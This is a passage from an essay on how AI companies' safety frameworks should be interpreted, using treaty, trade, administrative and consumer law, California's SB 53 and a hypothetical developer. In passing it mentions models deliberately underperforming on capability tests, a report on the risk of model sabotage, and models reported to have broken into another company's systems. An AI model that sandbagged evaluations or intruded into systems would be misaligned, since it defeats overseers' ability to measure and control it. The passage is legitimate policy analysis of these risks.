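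Two decisions from 2009 show how this works when circumstances have changed since the signing. The first concerns the San Juan River. An 1858 treaty put the border between Costa Rica and Nicaragua on the Costa Rican bank, so the water is Nicaragua's, but gave Costa Rica a perpetual right of free navigation "con objetos de comercio". A century and a half later, Costa Ricans were taking tourists along the river, and Nicaragua objected that in 1858 "comercio" meant trade in goods. Boats were already carrying passengers profitably on the river at that time, but according to Nicaragua nobody called that commerce, and there were no tourists. Costa Rica answered that the word covered almost any dealings between people, including villagers' visits to each other and trips by public officials.

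The International Court of Justice rejected both readings in *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009). Costa Rica's reading would have covered almost every boat on the river, which would have left the parties no reason to mention commerce. The court added that when a treaty states the purpose for which a right may be used, it normally excludes other purposes.

In ruling against Nicaragua, the court agreed that the common intention of the two states in 1858 was decisive, and that this sometimes ties a word to its original meaning. But the parties to a treaty may also intend a word's meaning to change. The court presumes that they did if they used a generic term, must have known that its meaning was likely to evolve, and made an agreement for a very long or unlimited period. "Comercio" is generic, because it refers to a class of activity, and the treaty was perpetual. The treaty's object, which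 was to settle the border permanently, supported the same conclusion. Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ’s Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009) quotes the legal scholar Marko Milanovic's summary, that the word gets a new meaning every time someone applies the treaty. Carrying passengers, including tourists, therefore counts as commerce if they pay more than a token price, but boats on government business do not qualify.

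Villagers on the Costa Rican bank also used the river to take children to school and to reach a doctor. Nobody paid for these trips, so they weren't commerce in either the original or the modern sense. The court still found that the villagers had a minimal right to make them. It conceded that the navigation clause did not contain this right, but inferred it from the treaty as a whole, its object and purpose, and the fact that the parties had drawn the border along an inhabited bank with poor roads behind it. It reasoned that they could not have meant to cut people off from the essentials of life.

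The second decision came from the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which heard appeals in trade disputes. China joined the WTO in 2001 with a schedule of services that it promised to open to foreign companies. One entry was "sound recording distribution services". China later barred companies with foreign investment from distributing music electronically, and the United States complained. *Technological Change and the Timing of GATS Schedules* (2009) describes the US position that the entry covered recorded sound whether or not it came as a physical product. China argued that it had promised to open only the trade in physical products such as CDs.

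The WTO Appellate Body sided with the United States in *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products*. A "recording" can be the recorded content as well as the disc, and the services agreement itself refers to the "distribution" of services, which are intangible. China had not written any limit into the entry. The Appellate Body thought it would have reached the same result using the words' 2001 meanings. It added that the terms were "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time", in an agreement that its members had joined for an indefinite period. If each country's terms kept the meaning they had on the day it joined, two countries that made commitments in the same words could have different obligations.

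China also argued that when the meaning of an obligation is in doubt, it should be read in the way that least burdens the state that owes it. The Appellate Body answered that no doubt remained about the meaning. It added that it was looking for the common intention of all the members, not China's alone.

Both decisions suggest that a generic term in a lasting agreement covers things that come to fit it later. But purpose mattered less in them than a supporter of this view might like. The Appellate Body found that none of the aims in the agreement's preamble gave specific guidance about sound recordings, and it relied on the words and their context. The presumption about generic terms is officially a presumption about what the parties intended. In the music case, the first-instance panel had also found that people were already selling music electronically before China's schedule took effect,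 so the case did not involve a real surprise. The villagers are the best example of purpose adding something that the words left out, and the court gave them only the minimum.

AI policies pass the first half of this test easily. "Model", "agent" and "deployment" name classes of things, and the companies were surely more aware than the diplomats of 1858 that those classes would change. The second half is harder to pass, because neither Costa Rica nor Nicaragua could rewrite the treaty alone, whereas OpenAI can revise its framework whenever it likes and Anthropic had reached the fifth version of its policy by February 2026. Readers have less reason to update a text by interpretation if its author can easily update it. But a policy can go out of date between revisions, and the company may be slow to make revisions that cost it money.

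### Several purposes at once

Reading a policy by its purpose requires knowing the purpose, and companies give several. OpenAI wants its Preparedness Framework to minimise the risk of severe harm. It also wants to unlock the benefits of the technology, and to be accountable so that "the public, governments, and our industry peers can trust" that it follows the policy. It adds the aim of avoiding "a race to the bottom on safety" in a clause about other developers.

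Anthropic had a similar mix of aims in 2023, some directed at its own staff and others at rivals and governments. It now counts laws in California, New York and the European Union as partial successes because they require developers to publish safety frameworks.

Usually the same action serves all of these purposes. When a company adds safeguards to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, it lowers the risk, shows that it keeps its word and sets an example. But suppose one of Larkfield's rivals releases a model that can break into well-defended networks. The model has no safeguards, and anyone can download it. Larkfield has a model that is about as capable, and the safeguards for it are six months away.

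Telling Larkfield to follow the purpose of its pledge doesn't settle whether it should release the model now, because different purposes favor different answers. If the purpose is to prevent harm, Larkfield can make a decent case for release. Criminals already have the rival's model, and hospitals and banks could use Larkfield's to find their weaknesses first. If the purpose is to give outsiders grounds for trust, Larkfield should wait, because it made its promise without exceptions and outsiders can't easily tell an honest calculation about risk from an excuse. Waiting also seems better if the purpose is to encourage rivals to behave well, since releasing the model would teach everyone that a pledge lasts only until a competitor ignores it. Larkfield might reply that it can't influence anyone if it falls behind.

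OpenAI dealt with a case like this in advance. Its 2025 framework allows it to reduce its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back this up. These conditions match the purposes fairly closely. The judgment about risk concerns harm, the public acknowledgment concerns trust, and the requirement to stay more protective concerns the race. The clause may be too generous, but it shows readers how OpenAI would trade one purpose against another.

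Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its policy. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. It now commits to delaying its most capable models in only two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its serious competitors can already make such an argument, it will delay until it can too. It does not commit to delaying if careless competitors are close behind.

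A determined purposivist could have reached the same result without amending the old policy. They could have argued that the policy existed to reduce catastrophic risk and that a lone pause would increase that risk, so the duty to pause must lapse whenever rivals keep going. That reading would have used the promise's purpose to make an unconditional promise conditional. Anthropic publicly amended the text instead.

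The old policy had left the safeguards for the highest levels undefined, and Anthropic also considered avoiding the requirement less openly, by defining those safeguards so that they were easy to meet. It decided that this would undermine "the intended spirit of the RSP". Defenders of this view would hope for such a decision, because the company used the purpose of its policy to reject an option that suited it. However, it then removed the requirement that had made the option tempting.

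### How broadly to state a purpose

Even if Larkfield had only one purpose, readers could state it narrowly or broadly. Stated narrowly, the purpose might be to keep unskilled criminals from using Larkfield's models to break into networks. That covers the model that needs one hint per attack, because an unskilled person can guess which of two routes to take and try the other if the first fails. It doesn't cover the copies inside Larkfield's own network, which no criminal is using.

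If the pledge was meant to stop Larkfield's models from breaking into networks no matter who runs them, it covers those copies too. If it was meant to prevent serious crime with Larkfield's models, it also covers the model that talks bank clerks into transferring money. If Larkfield wanted its models to do more good than harm, the pledge might cover everything the company makes, or it might not cover even the hacking model if that model had enough good uses. All of these are true descriptions of what Larkfield wanted. The broader the description, the less the pledge's wording matters, and under the broadest one the pledge amounts to a general promise to do good.

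Reading a pledge by its purpose can make it less strict, though people who favour this approach often expect the opposite. In both Fuller's truck and Bray's squirrels, the purpose makes a rule apply to less than its words do. Suppose Larkfield lends its hacking model to a hospital's security staff so that they can test the hospital's own network. This is a release, and Larkfield has no safeguards against misuse yet, so the pledge's wording forbids it. If the pledge was meant to keep the model away from criminals, Larkfield can say that the loan is harmless and that the pledge doesn't apply. It may well be right about one hospital, but it could then make the same argument for a bank and for a consulting firm with 400 employees.

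A policy's purpose can also narrow its scope when a company rewrites it. OpenAI now gives a risk full thresholds only if it meets five criteria: the route to harm is plausible, the capability can be measured, the harm would be severe, people could not cause it with existing tools, and it would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion did not meet the severity criterion, and OpenAI added that many of the problems with it need society-wide solutions. OpenAI could not have made this argument if it had described its aim as preventing harm from AI in general.

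Severity doesn't explain all the changes. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons down to its Research Categories, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A reader who knew only that the framework was meant to prevent thousands of deaths would have expected nuclear weapons to stay near the top of the list.

### Who picks the purpose

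The obvious objection is that whoever chooses the purpose can determine the result. This is a problem even with judges, who have no stake in the outcome, and it is worse with AI policies because the company that chooses the purpose does have a stake. Anthropic's version 3.0 makes its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, responsible for "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and a purpose gives that officer more discretion than a definition would. Looking for the mischief instead may not help. *Getting into Mischief*, a reply to Bray, argues that the mischief is hard to separate from the purpose and hard to identify in a principled and reliable way.

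One reply is to use only purposes that the text states. Anyone can read those, and a company can't invent them after a dispute begins. The US Supreme Court has long used the purposes written into statutes to rule out interpretations that conflict with them, although it rarely draws attention to this. The ICJ looked to the preamble and first article of the 1858 treaty when it considered the villagers. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and makes purpose part of its definition of a chemical weapon.

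Stated purposes are often too general to help, as the Appellate Body found with the preamble about trade in services. Anthropic aims to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large", which would fit almost any decision it might make. OpenAI does better because it lists a specific risk beside each capability threshold. For the High threshold in biology and chemistry, the risk is that terror attacks by non-state actors with known kinds of weapon become much more likely and more frequent. Naming the risk settles how broadly to state the purpose and makes the word "meaningful" easier to apply. A model that reliably corrects the mistakes that ruin a novice's laboratory work has probably given meaningful assistance in the relevant sense, while one that helps students pass biology exams has not.

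Another reply is to consult the purpose only where the wording is unclear. The company then can't use the purpose to escape a plain duty, and its critics can't use it to add an unwritten one. Larkfield's phrase "without human help" is vague, and given what the pledge was for, "help" could reasonably mean skilled help. On that reading, the model that needs a hint has met the trigger. By the same approach, "a model" includes two models that break in together, because a network's owner is no better off when two models attack instead of one.

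Fuller would not have accepted this limit, because he thought readers need the purpose to tell whether the wording is in doubt. Nobody would call "vehicle" ambiguous for a working truck until somebody mentioned the pedestal. Bray also wants readers to consider the mischief from the beginning, not only when the wording is unclear. But without the limit, the objection about picking results is very hard to answer, since any clear word becomes doubtful once a reader has a purpose that conflicts with it. If the limit stays, the view no longer helps with the case that made it attractive, because "release" leaves no doubt about the thousands of copies inside Larkfield's network and readers would never consult the pledge's purpose.

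## The view that the author's intended meaning decides, and who may overrule the author

A company usually knows more about its own pledge than anyone else. Its staff chose the words and know which attacks they feared at the time. They run the tests and see results they can't publish without helping criminals. When a model does something unexpected, they may have only days to decide whether the pledge applies, and outsiders may not yet know the model exists. People who favour the author's reading conclude that the company should settle what its pledge covers.

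In the Larkfield example, the model needs one hint per attack. Larkfield's testers might know that it stalls only because their equipment wipes its memory every hour, and that a customer could fix this in an afternoon. That would be a good reason to treat the trigger as met. They might also know that Larkfield wrote "without human help" because it was worried about attacks on thousands of networks at once, which nobody could guide by hand. If the model does need its hint, that would be a reason to treat the trigger as not met. An outsider with only the published text would know neither fact.

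This argument mixes a claim about what the pledge means with a claim about who has the authority to interpret it. Even if the pledge means whatever Larkfield meant when it wrote it, Larkfield's current managers might be bad judges of that. The drafters may have left, or may have disagreed with each other. A memo from the year of drafting that describes the feared attack is better evidence than the chief executive's memory during a dispute. So someone could accept that the author's meaning decides and still want an outsider to determine it. The AI companies also claim the authority to interpret their own pledges.

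### What the policies claim

The Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for "the final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. OpenAI gives no criteria for these decisions. It promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but not its reasoning for deciding that a model falls outside the framework.

It is unclear whether the group's determination is final, because an appendix gives OpenAI's leadership "all final decisions". But under the canon that a specific clause takes precedence over a general one, the group should keep its power over coverage. This may matter little in practice, because the leadership appoints the group and picks its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs.

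OpenAI's "holistic judgment" about thresholds is easier to defend. A test can be badly designed, and a model may do worse in a test than in real use, sometimes deliberately. OpenAI therefore treats any one set of results as a lower bound on what a model can do. A company that had to follow its scores mechanically would have to ignore these problems. Discretion can also make OpenAI stricter. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule this out.

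At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy. The officer and the chief executive together make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy as a result. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already impose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the board, must also approve the risk report.

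Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A report counts as significantly redacted if the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust judges that it is. On the natural reading, one such judgment is enough, even if the other three disagree. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic itself concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research.

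That threshold is also the clearest example of an author explaining what it meant. After the April 2026 revision, which Anthropic made partly to reflect its "underlying intent", people asked whether AI progress would cross the threshold if it were steady or slowing, but still dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. In July Anthropic answered that it would not, because Anthropic wanted to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Nobody could have worked out this answer from the original phrase about compressing two years of progress into one.

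Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does not name anyone to interpret it. An "appropriate governance function" can approve a small release, such as one to a few trusted testers, without a full assessment of dangerous capabilities, even if the model has reached a threshold. A later version of a model needs a new assessment only if the company believes the version's added capability could seriously undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and it reviews its own adherence to the framework at least once a year.

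In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI complains that the framework's governance section doesn't explain who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. OpenAI's clause may give a committee too much power, but outsiders know which committee to ask.

### Judging one's own case

A legal principle holds that nobody should be the judge in their own case. James Madison explained in *The Federalist* in 1787 that a man's interest "would certainly bias his judgment" and might well corrupt his integrity. In *Dr. Bonham's Case* (1610), Edward Coke objected that London's College of Physicians could fine a doctor for practising without its licence and keep half the fine. An AI company has far more at stake when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer may delay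 its most valuable product by months.

The principle doesn't assume dishonesty. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that when companies write their own safety rules and assess their own performance under them, while competitors gain from every delay, the results are predictable even if no one involved is negligent. A manager who would never lie about a test may still find the permissive reading of an unclear phrase slightly more natural.

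The company has to interpret its pledge first, because somebody at Larkfield must decide on Friday night whether to shut the model down, and no court will be available. But the principle only rules out giving the company the final say. A referee's decision can stand during a match and still be appealed afterwards. The argument from speed therefore supports letting the company act on its own reading, but it doesn't show that the reading is correct.

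A company can also avoid relying on its own judgment by doing what the duty requires whenever the trigger is in doubt. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which would have required a written case on the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for its stronger models. This is a good practice, but a company is less likely to follow it when the duty is to stop selling something than when it is to write a report.

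### When American courts trust the author

American courts have long dealt with rules whose authors also interpret them. Federal agencies write detailed regulations under powers Congress gives them, and then have to decide what those regulations mean. From 1945 the Supreme Court generally accepted an agency's reading of its own regulation unless that reading was plainly wrong. The Court reconsidered this practice in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019).

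James Kisor, a Vietnam War veteran, applied to the Department of Veterans Affairs for disability benefits in 1982 and was turned down. He tried again in 2006, and the department granted the benefits, but only from that year. A regulation allowed an earlier date if the department had overlooked "relevant" service records. Kisor had new records showing that he had been in combat. The department replied that they weren't relevant, because it had turned him down in 1982 for lack of a diagnosis and had never doubted his combat service. A lower court deferred to the department's reading of "relevant".

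Justice Elena Kagan wrote the Supreme Court's main opinion. Her defence of deference resembles the case for trusting AI companies: someone puzzled by a memo would naturally ask the person who wrote it, and agencies understand their subjects better than judges do. One of her examples was an airport security rule on liquids and gels. It's unclear whether the rule covers a jar of truffle pâté, and Congress would presumably prefer the security agency to decide. Justice Neil Gorsuch wanted to abolish the practice, partly because it lets the same body write a law and decide what it means. The court kept it by five votes to four, but a majority set conditions on it. (In 2024 the court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the statutes they administer, without overruling *Kisor*.)

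Judges owe AI companies no deference of this kind, but the conditions are a useful test of when an outsider should accept a company's account of what its pledge means.

**Genuine ambiguity.** A judge must first try to interpret the rule by ordinary methods, such as examining its text, structure, history and purpose. If these give an answer, the agency's opinion doesn't matter. Suppose Larkfield sells access to its hacking model over the internet and says this isn't a "release" because the model's files never leave its own computers. Ordinary readers would call it a release, so Larkfield's explanation deserves no weight. OpenAI's clause on coverage also applies only "in cases of ambiguity", but the committee that resolves the ambiguity also decides whether there is one, a decision that *Kisor* gives to a judge.

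The agency's reading is reasonable only if the text leaves that meaning open. Anthropic's April explanation of its research threshold meets this requirement, because readers had already found two meanings in the threshold and the company picked one. It would not have met the requirement if Anthropic had announced that compressing two years of progress into one meant quadrupling the rate of progress, because the text describes a doubling.

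The reading must be the agency's official position, issued by people who can speak for the agency, so an informal memo by junior staff isn't enough. For an AI company, a published change log or system card should count, but not an engineer's social media post. This condition is hard to apply to Google DeepMind's framework, which doesn't identify who can speak for the company about what the framework means.

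Deference to an agency makes sense only where its specialist knowledge helps. OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capability refers to "reasonably hardened targets", and security engineers are better than judges at deciding which targets those are. But they are no better than judges at deciding whether lending a model to a business partner counts as deployment. Many disputes about scope are of this second kind, which weakens the companies' claim to decide them.

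An agency's reading must reflect its fair and considered judgment, so a judge should not defer to an excuse produced for a lawsuit or to a new reading that unfairly surprises people who relied on an old one. Anthropic's July revision does fairly well by this standard. Narrowing the threshold might look suspicious, but the company published the revision four months before announcing in its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold anyway. Anthropic did worse when it replaced placeholder tests in 2024, because it acknowledged the ambiguity in its policy only afterwards.

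Larkfield's stalled model shows how the conditions work together. "Human help" is vague, and how much an attack depends on a hint is partly a technical question. Outsiders would have good reason to accept Larkfield's reading if it had recorded before the dispute that it was worried about attacks too numerous for anyone to guide, but not if it first mentioned this worry on the day it wanted to release the model.

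Agencies also face checks that companies lack. They must usually invite public comments before adopting a regulation, and Congress can overrule them. Kisor's case shows that an agency can win without deference when its reading is sound. The Supreme Court sent the case back, and in 2020 the lower court ruled for the department again, this time because it found the meaning of "relevant" clear.

### California makes the pledge a duty

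Until 2026, nobody outside an AI company could easily force it to follow its safety policy. California changed this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenues above $500 million.

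These large developers must write and publish a safety framework and "comply with" it (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk and manages its internal use of models. Catastrophic risk means the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One such kind is a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The law doesn't prescribe particular thresholds or safeguards, so each company chooses its own and must then keep to them.

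SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements to the public about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that honestly believed an absurd reading of its own policy would not qualify.

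The committee describes this exception as part of the ban on false statements and does not mention a similar one for the duty to comply. Suppose Larkfield sincerely misreads its framework, releases a model that the framework covers, and announces that it has complied. Good faith might excuse the announcement but not the release.

The author therefore does not have the final say over what a framework means. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state's attorney general can sue over violations, and a judge would then have to decide what the framework required. However, a company could try to regain that authority by writing a framework that makes an internal committee the final judge of what it covers. The company could then argue that it complied simply by asking the committee. A judge might accept this argument for a close technical question, but it would be much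 harder to accept when the answer is plain, because then a company could comply with any framework by deciding that it didn't apply.

A company may change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic goes further, promising to publish new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy on or before the day they take effect. The 30-day rule makes it harder to weaken a promise in secret, but it also gives companies a reason to call a change an interpretation, because they can keep a generous reading of the existing words internal. An employee could still report such a reading, and SB 53 protects certain employees who do.

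The penalties are small. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. They also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The law does little to help with decisions that have to be made in days. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law contains no emergency response and argues that a federal law should give government experts the authority to act quickly when a catastrophe is close.

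In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and tighter security throughout development. One executive he interviewed thought this might prevent real harm and also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors.

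### Which OpenAI text binds?

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published on 28 May 2026, applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to the company's legal obligations. OpenAI now has two documents that cover many of the same dangers but contain different promises.

The difference is greatest for the most dangerous models. The new document's highest cybersecurity tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical capability almost word for word. But it omits the instruction to halt further development of a model with that capability, and allows OpenAI to approve continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. This suggests that OpenAI should not continue if the risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI judges what is acceptable.

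The new document is broader in other respects. It counts a risk as severe if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths, rather than thousands. It also adopts the California and European laws' definitions of which models are covered, so OpenAI can't use its Safety Advisory Group to settle that question. A court could decide for itself whether a model fits those definitions.

OpenAI identifies the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, so the legal duty to comply most naturally applies to that text. The attorney general could reply that OpenAI describes this new document and the Preparedness Framework as "together" setting out its practices. The new document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployments, and a judge might well treat that appendix as part of the legal text. But California probably can't directly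 enforce the rule on halting development, because the new document doesn't mention it and OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law.

The law still limits how OpenAI can describe the Preparedness Framework, because the ban on misleading statements covers what a developer tells the public about managing catastrophic risk, in any document. If OpenAI announced that it had halted work on a model when it had not, it could break the law even though halting was voluntary.

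Anthropic divided its promises in the same way before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a plan, on 19 December 2025. Anthropic said this Frontier Compliance Framework would cover compliance with the law, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its "voluntary safety policy". In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic used "catastrophic risk" in what it called its plain meaning, for dangers such as threats to human existence, and left the statutory definition to its compliance documents.

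Google DeepMind does not appear to have split its framework. The GovAI commentator tentatively welcomed this, and thought the other two companies had not needed to split theirs. A single text is easier for outsiders, because someone who reads a strict promise in it doesn't have to check whether the company has put the enforceable version somewhere else.

### Consumer law and the European code

US consumer protection law departs furthest from the author's reading. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably on a point that matters to their choices. If a claim has more than one reasonable meaning and one of them is false, the seller is responsible for that meaning even without intending it. In 2014, for example, the messaging company Snapchat settled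 FTC charges that it had deceived users by promising that messages would disappear, when recipients had several easy ways to keep them.

By this standard, it wouldn't matter what Larkfield privately meant by "release". The FTC would ask what Larkfield's customers reasonably took the word to mean, and whether that affected their decision to buy. The second question could protect many AI companies because, although a hospital might choose a supplier for its safety policy, most people who use a chatbot have never read one.

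The FTC has begun to use this power on AI companies. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had demanded information from both companies while investigating possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, so none of this shows that either company deceived anyone.

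In Europe, companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises one measure as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk, with an explanation of how they guide decisions. Signatories therefore have less freedom to leave a threshold vague than they do under SB 53. OpenAI's European company is responsible for following the code, and OpenAI promises to draw up a plan to correct any breach it finds. But the European Commission can reach its own conclusion about whether a company has complied, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

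### The incentive to write vaguely

A company that must obey whatever it publishes has a reason to publish less. Scalia similarly argued that if courts let agencies interpret their own rules, agencies will write vague rules and decide later what the rules mean. Kagan answered him in a part of her *Kisor* opinion that only three other justices joined. She found hardly an anecdote to support the claim and pointed out that agencies want people to follow their rules, which is easier when the rules are clear.

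Her answer is less reassuring about AI companies. An agency loses something when its rules are vague, because it writes them for other people to obey, but a company writes its framework for itself, and the vaguer the text, the harder it is to break. SB 53 sets no minimum standard that would limit this, which was probably one of the concessions needed to pass it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states have adopted modest bills that mirror what the industry already does, while more demanding bills have failed.

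The evidence since January 2026 is mixed. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the earlier versions containing this promise had helped to inspire the laws. But fear of a Californian fine can't easily explain the change, because Anthropic had already moved its legal compliance to another document, and a $1 million fine would have been little deterrent anyway. Google DeepMind's April revision strengthened its policy in places, adding thresholds for lower levels of harm and raising the security standard for models that criminals could misuse. The GovAI commentator judged the revision an improvement overall but called one of the new thresholds "notably vague".

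Some thresholds in OpenAI's legal document are quite precise, copied from the Preparedness Framework, but others are barely specified. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and defines no tiers for it. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to the legal document, whereas the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework. The worry about vagueness therefore seems partly misplaced. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept ambitious promises, but in texts they describe as voluntary, which will make the promises harder for a regulator to enforce.

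Critics complained to the attorney general about GPT-5.3-Codex, but no public enforcement action under SB 53 appears to have followed by early December 2026. No court appears to have interpreted a company's safety framework either. Until one does, a company's reading of its own pledge will usually stand unless its board reverses it.

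## The view that an unforeseen capability calls for a new agreement

People who interpret a pledge by its words, its purpose or its author's meaning assume that it already contains an answer. Others think this assumption is often false. If nobody at Larkfield thought about fraud, Larkfield decided nothing about a model that talks bank clerks into transferring money, and the pledge contains no answer for readers to find. A manager who says the pledge doesn't cover this model, because fraud isn't hacking, is making a new decision and presenting it as one Larkfield made years ago. So is a critic who says the pledge does cover it, because Larkfield was really worried about crime.

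Applying a commitment's trigger to a new danger also applies the duty attached to it, which may not fit. Larkfield promised safeguards against misuse, which for a hacking model might mean refusing to write attacks on software. But a con artist asks for what look like ordinary letters and phone calls, so the same kind of safeguard might catch almost nothing, or might stop honest customers from writing to their banks. Perhaps Larkfield should warn the banks instead. If a reader just declares that the old pledge applies, nobody has considered which duty suits the new danger. Someone writing a new pledge has to choose the trigger and the duty together.

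New text is also easier to criticise than a quiet reinterpretation, because it has a date and an author, who usually has to defend it on its merits.

The argument applies only to real gaps, and a general phrase such as "any model" doesn't leave a gap merely because a model is new. So people who hold this view still have to interpret a pledge to find its gaps. They also have to say what Larkfield may do with its model until there is a new agreement.

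### When a contract runs out

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what each side must do in every situation that might arise. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything, negotiating over unlikely events takes time, and a term that no court could check is hardly worth writing. A café that signs a ten-year milk contract, for example, won't discuss what happens if the city bans lorries.

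American courts fill some of these gaps themselves. Under section 204 of the Restatement, when the parties to a contract have not agreed on a term essential to their rights and duties, the court supplies a reasonable one. A builder whose contract gives no completion date gets a reasonable time to finish. In their comments, the drafters support the complaint about stretched words, observing that courts have sometimes disguised a term they were supplying as a literal or purposive reading of language about some other situation. Where the parties really had not agreed, the drafters wanted judges to apply community standards of fairness and policy rather than guess how the parties would have bargained.

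Section 204 also shows that a gap doesn't always require people to renegotiate. But it applies only when there is a contract and a court to complete it. When no outsider can fill the gap, the outcome depends on who controls the thing in dispute. Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for his work on contracts, argued that the owner of an asset decides how to use it in situations the contract doesn't cover. Larkfield owns the con-artist model, so if the pledge has a gap, the company can release the model tomorrow and has no reason to hurry into a new agreement that would prevent the release.

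In 1989, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes fill a gap in a contract with a term that the better-informed side would dislike, so that this side has a reason to raise the matter in advance. For Larkfield, such a term might forbid releasing a model with an obviously dangerous ability until the company has published a rule for it.

### When circumstances change

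Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on treaty law, a state may withdraw from a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. It may do so only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms what they still have to do under the treaty. A state can't use the rule to escape a treaty that fixes a boundary, or rely on a change that its own breach caused. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* describes the rule as well established in customary law but available only in exceptional circumstances.

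The exception for changed circumstances is narrow. In 1977 Hungary agreed with Czechoslovakia to build a system of dams on the Danube, but it later abandoned the work. Before the International Court of Justice, Hungary cited profound political changes, the project's worsening economics, and progress in environmental knowledge and law. The court rejected the argument in 1997 because it thought that these developments had not been completely unforeseen in 1977, and that the circumstances Hungary described had not been an essential basis of the two states' consent.

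An AI company would probably do no better, since it can hardly claim that it didn't foresee the new abilities that led it to write a conditional commitment. Article 62 also only releases states from duties, so no one could use it to extend Larkfield's pledge to cover fraud.

### A treaty that expected new inventions

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to plan for technology they could not foresee. Their Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems, usually called the ABM Treaty, restricted defences against nuclear missiles, because each side might build more missiles if the other could shoot them down. Each could defend two areas, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptor missiles per area.

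The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, defined an ABM system in Article II as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory, currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V barred both sides from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms.

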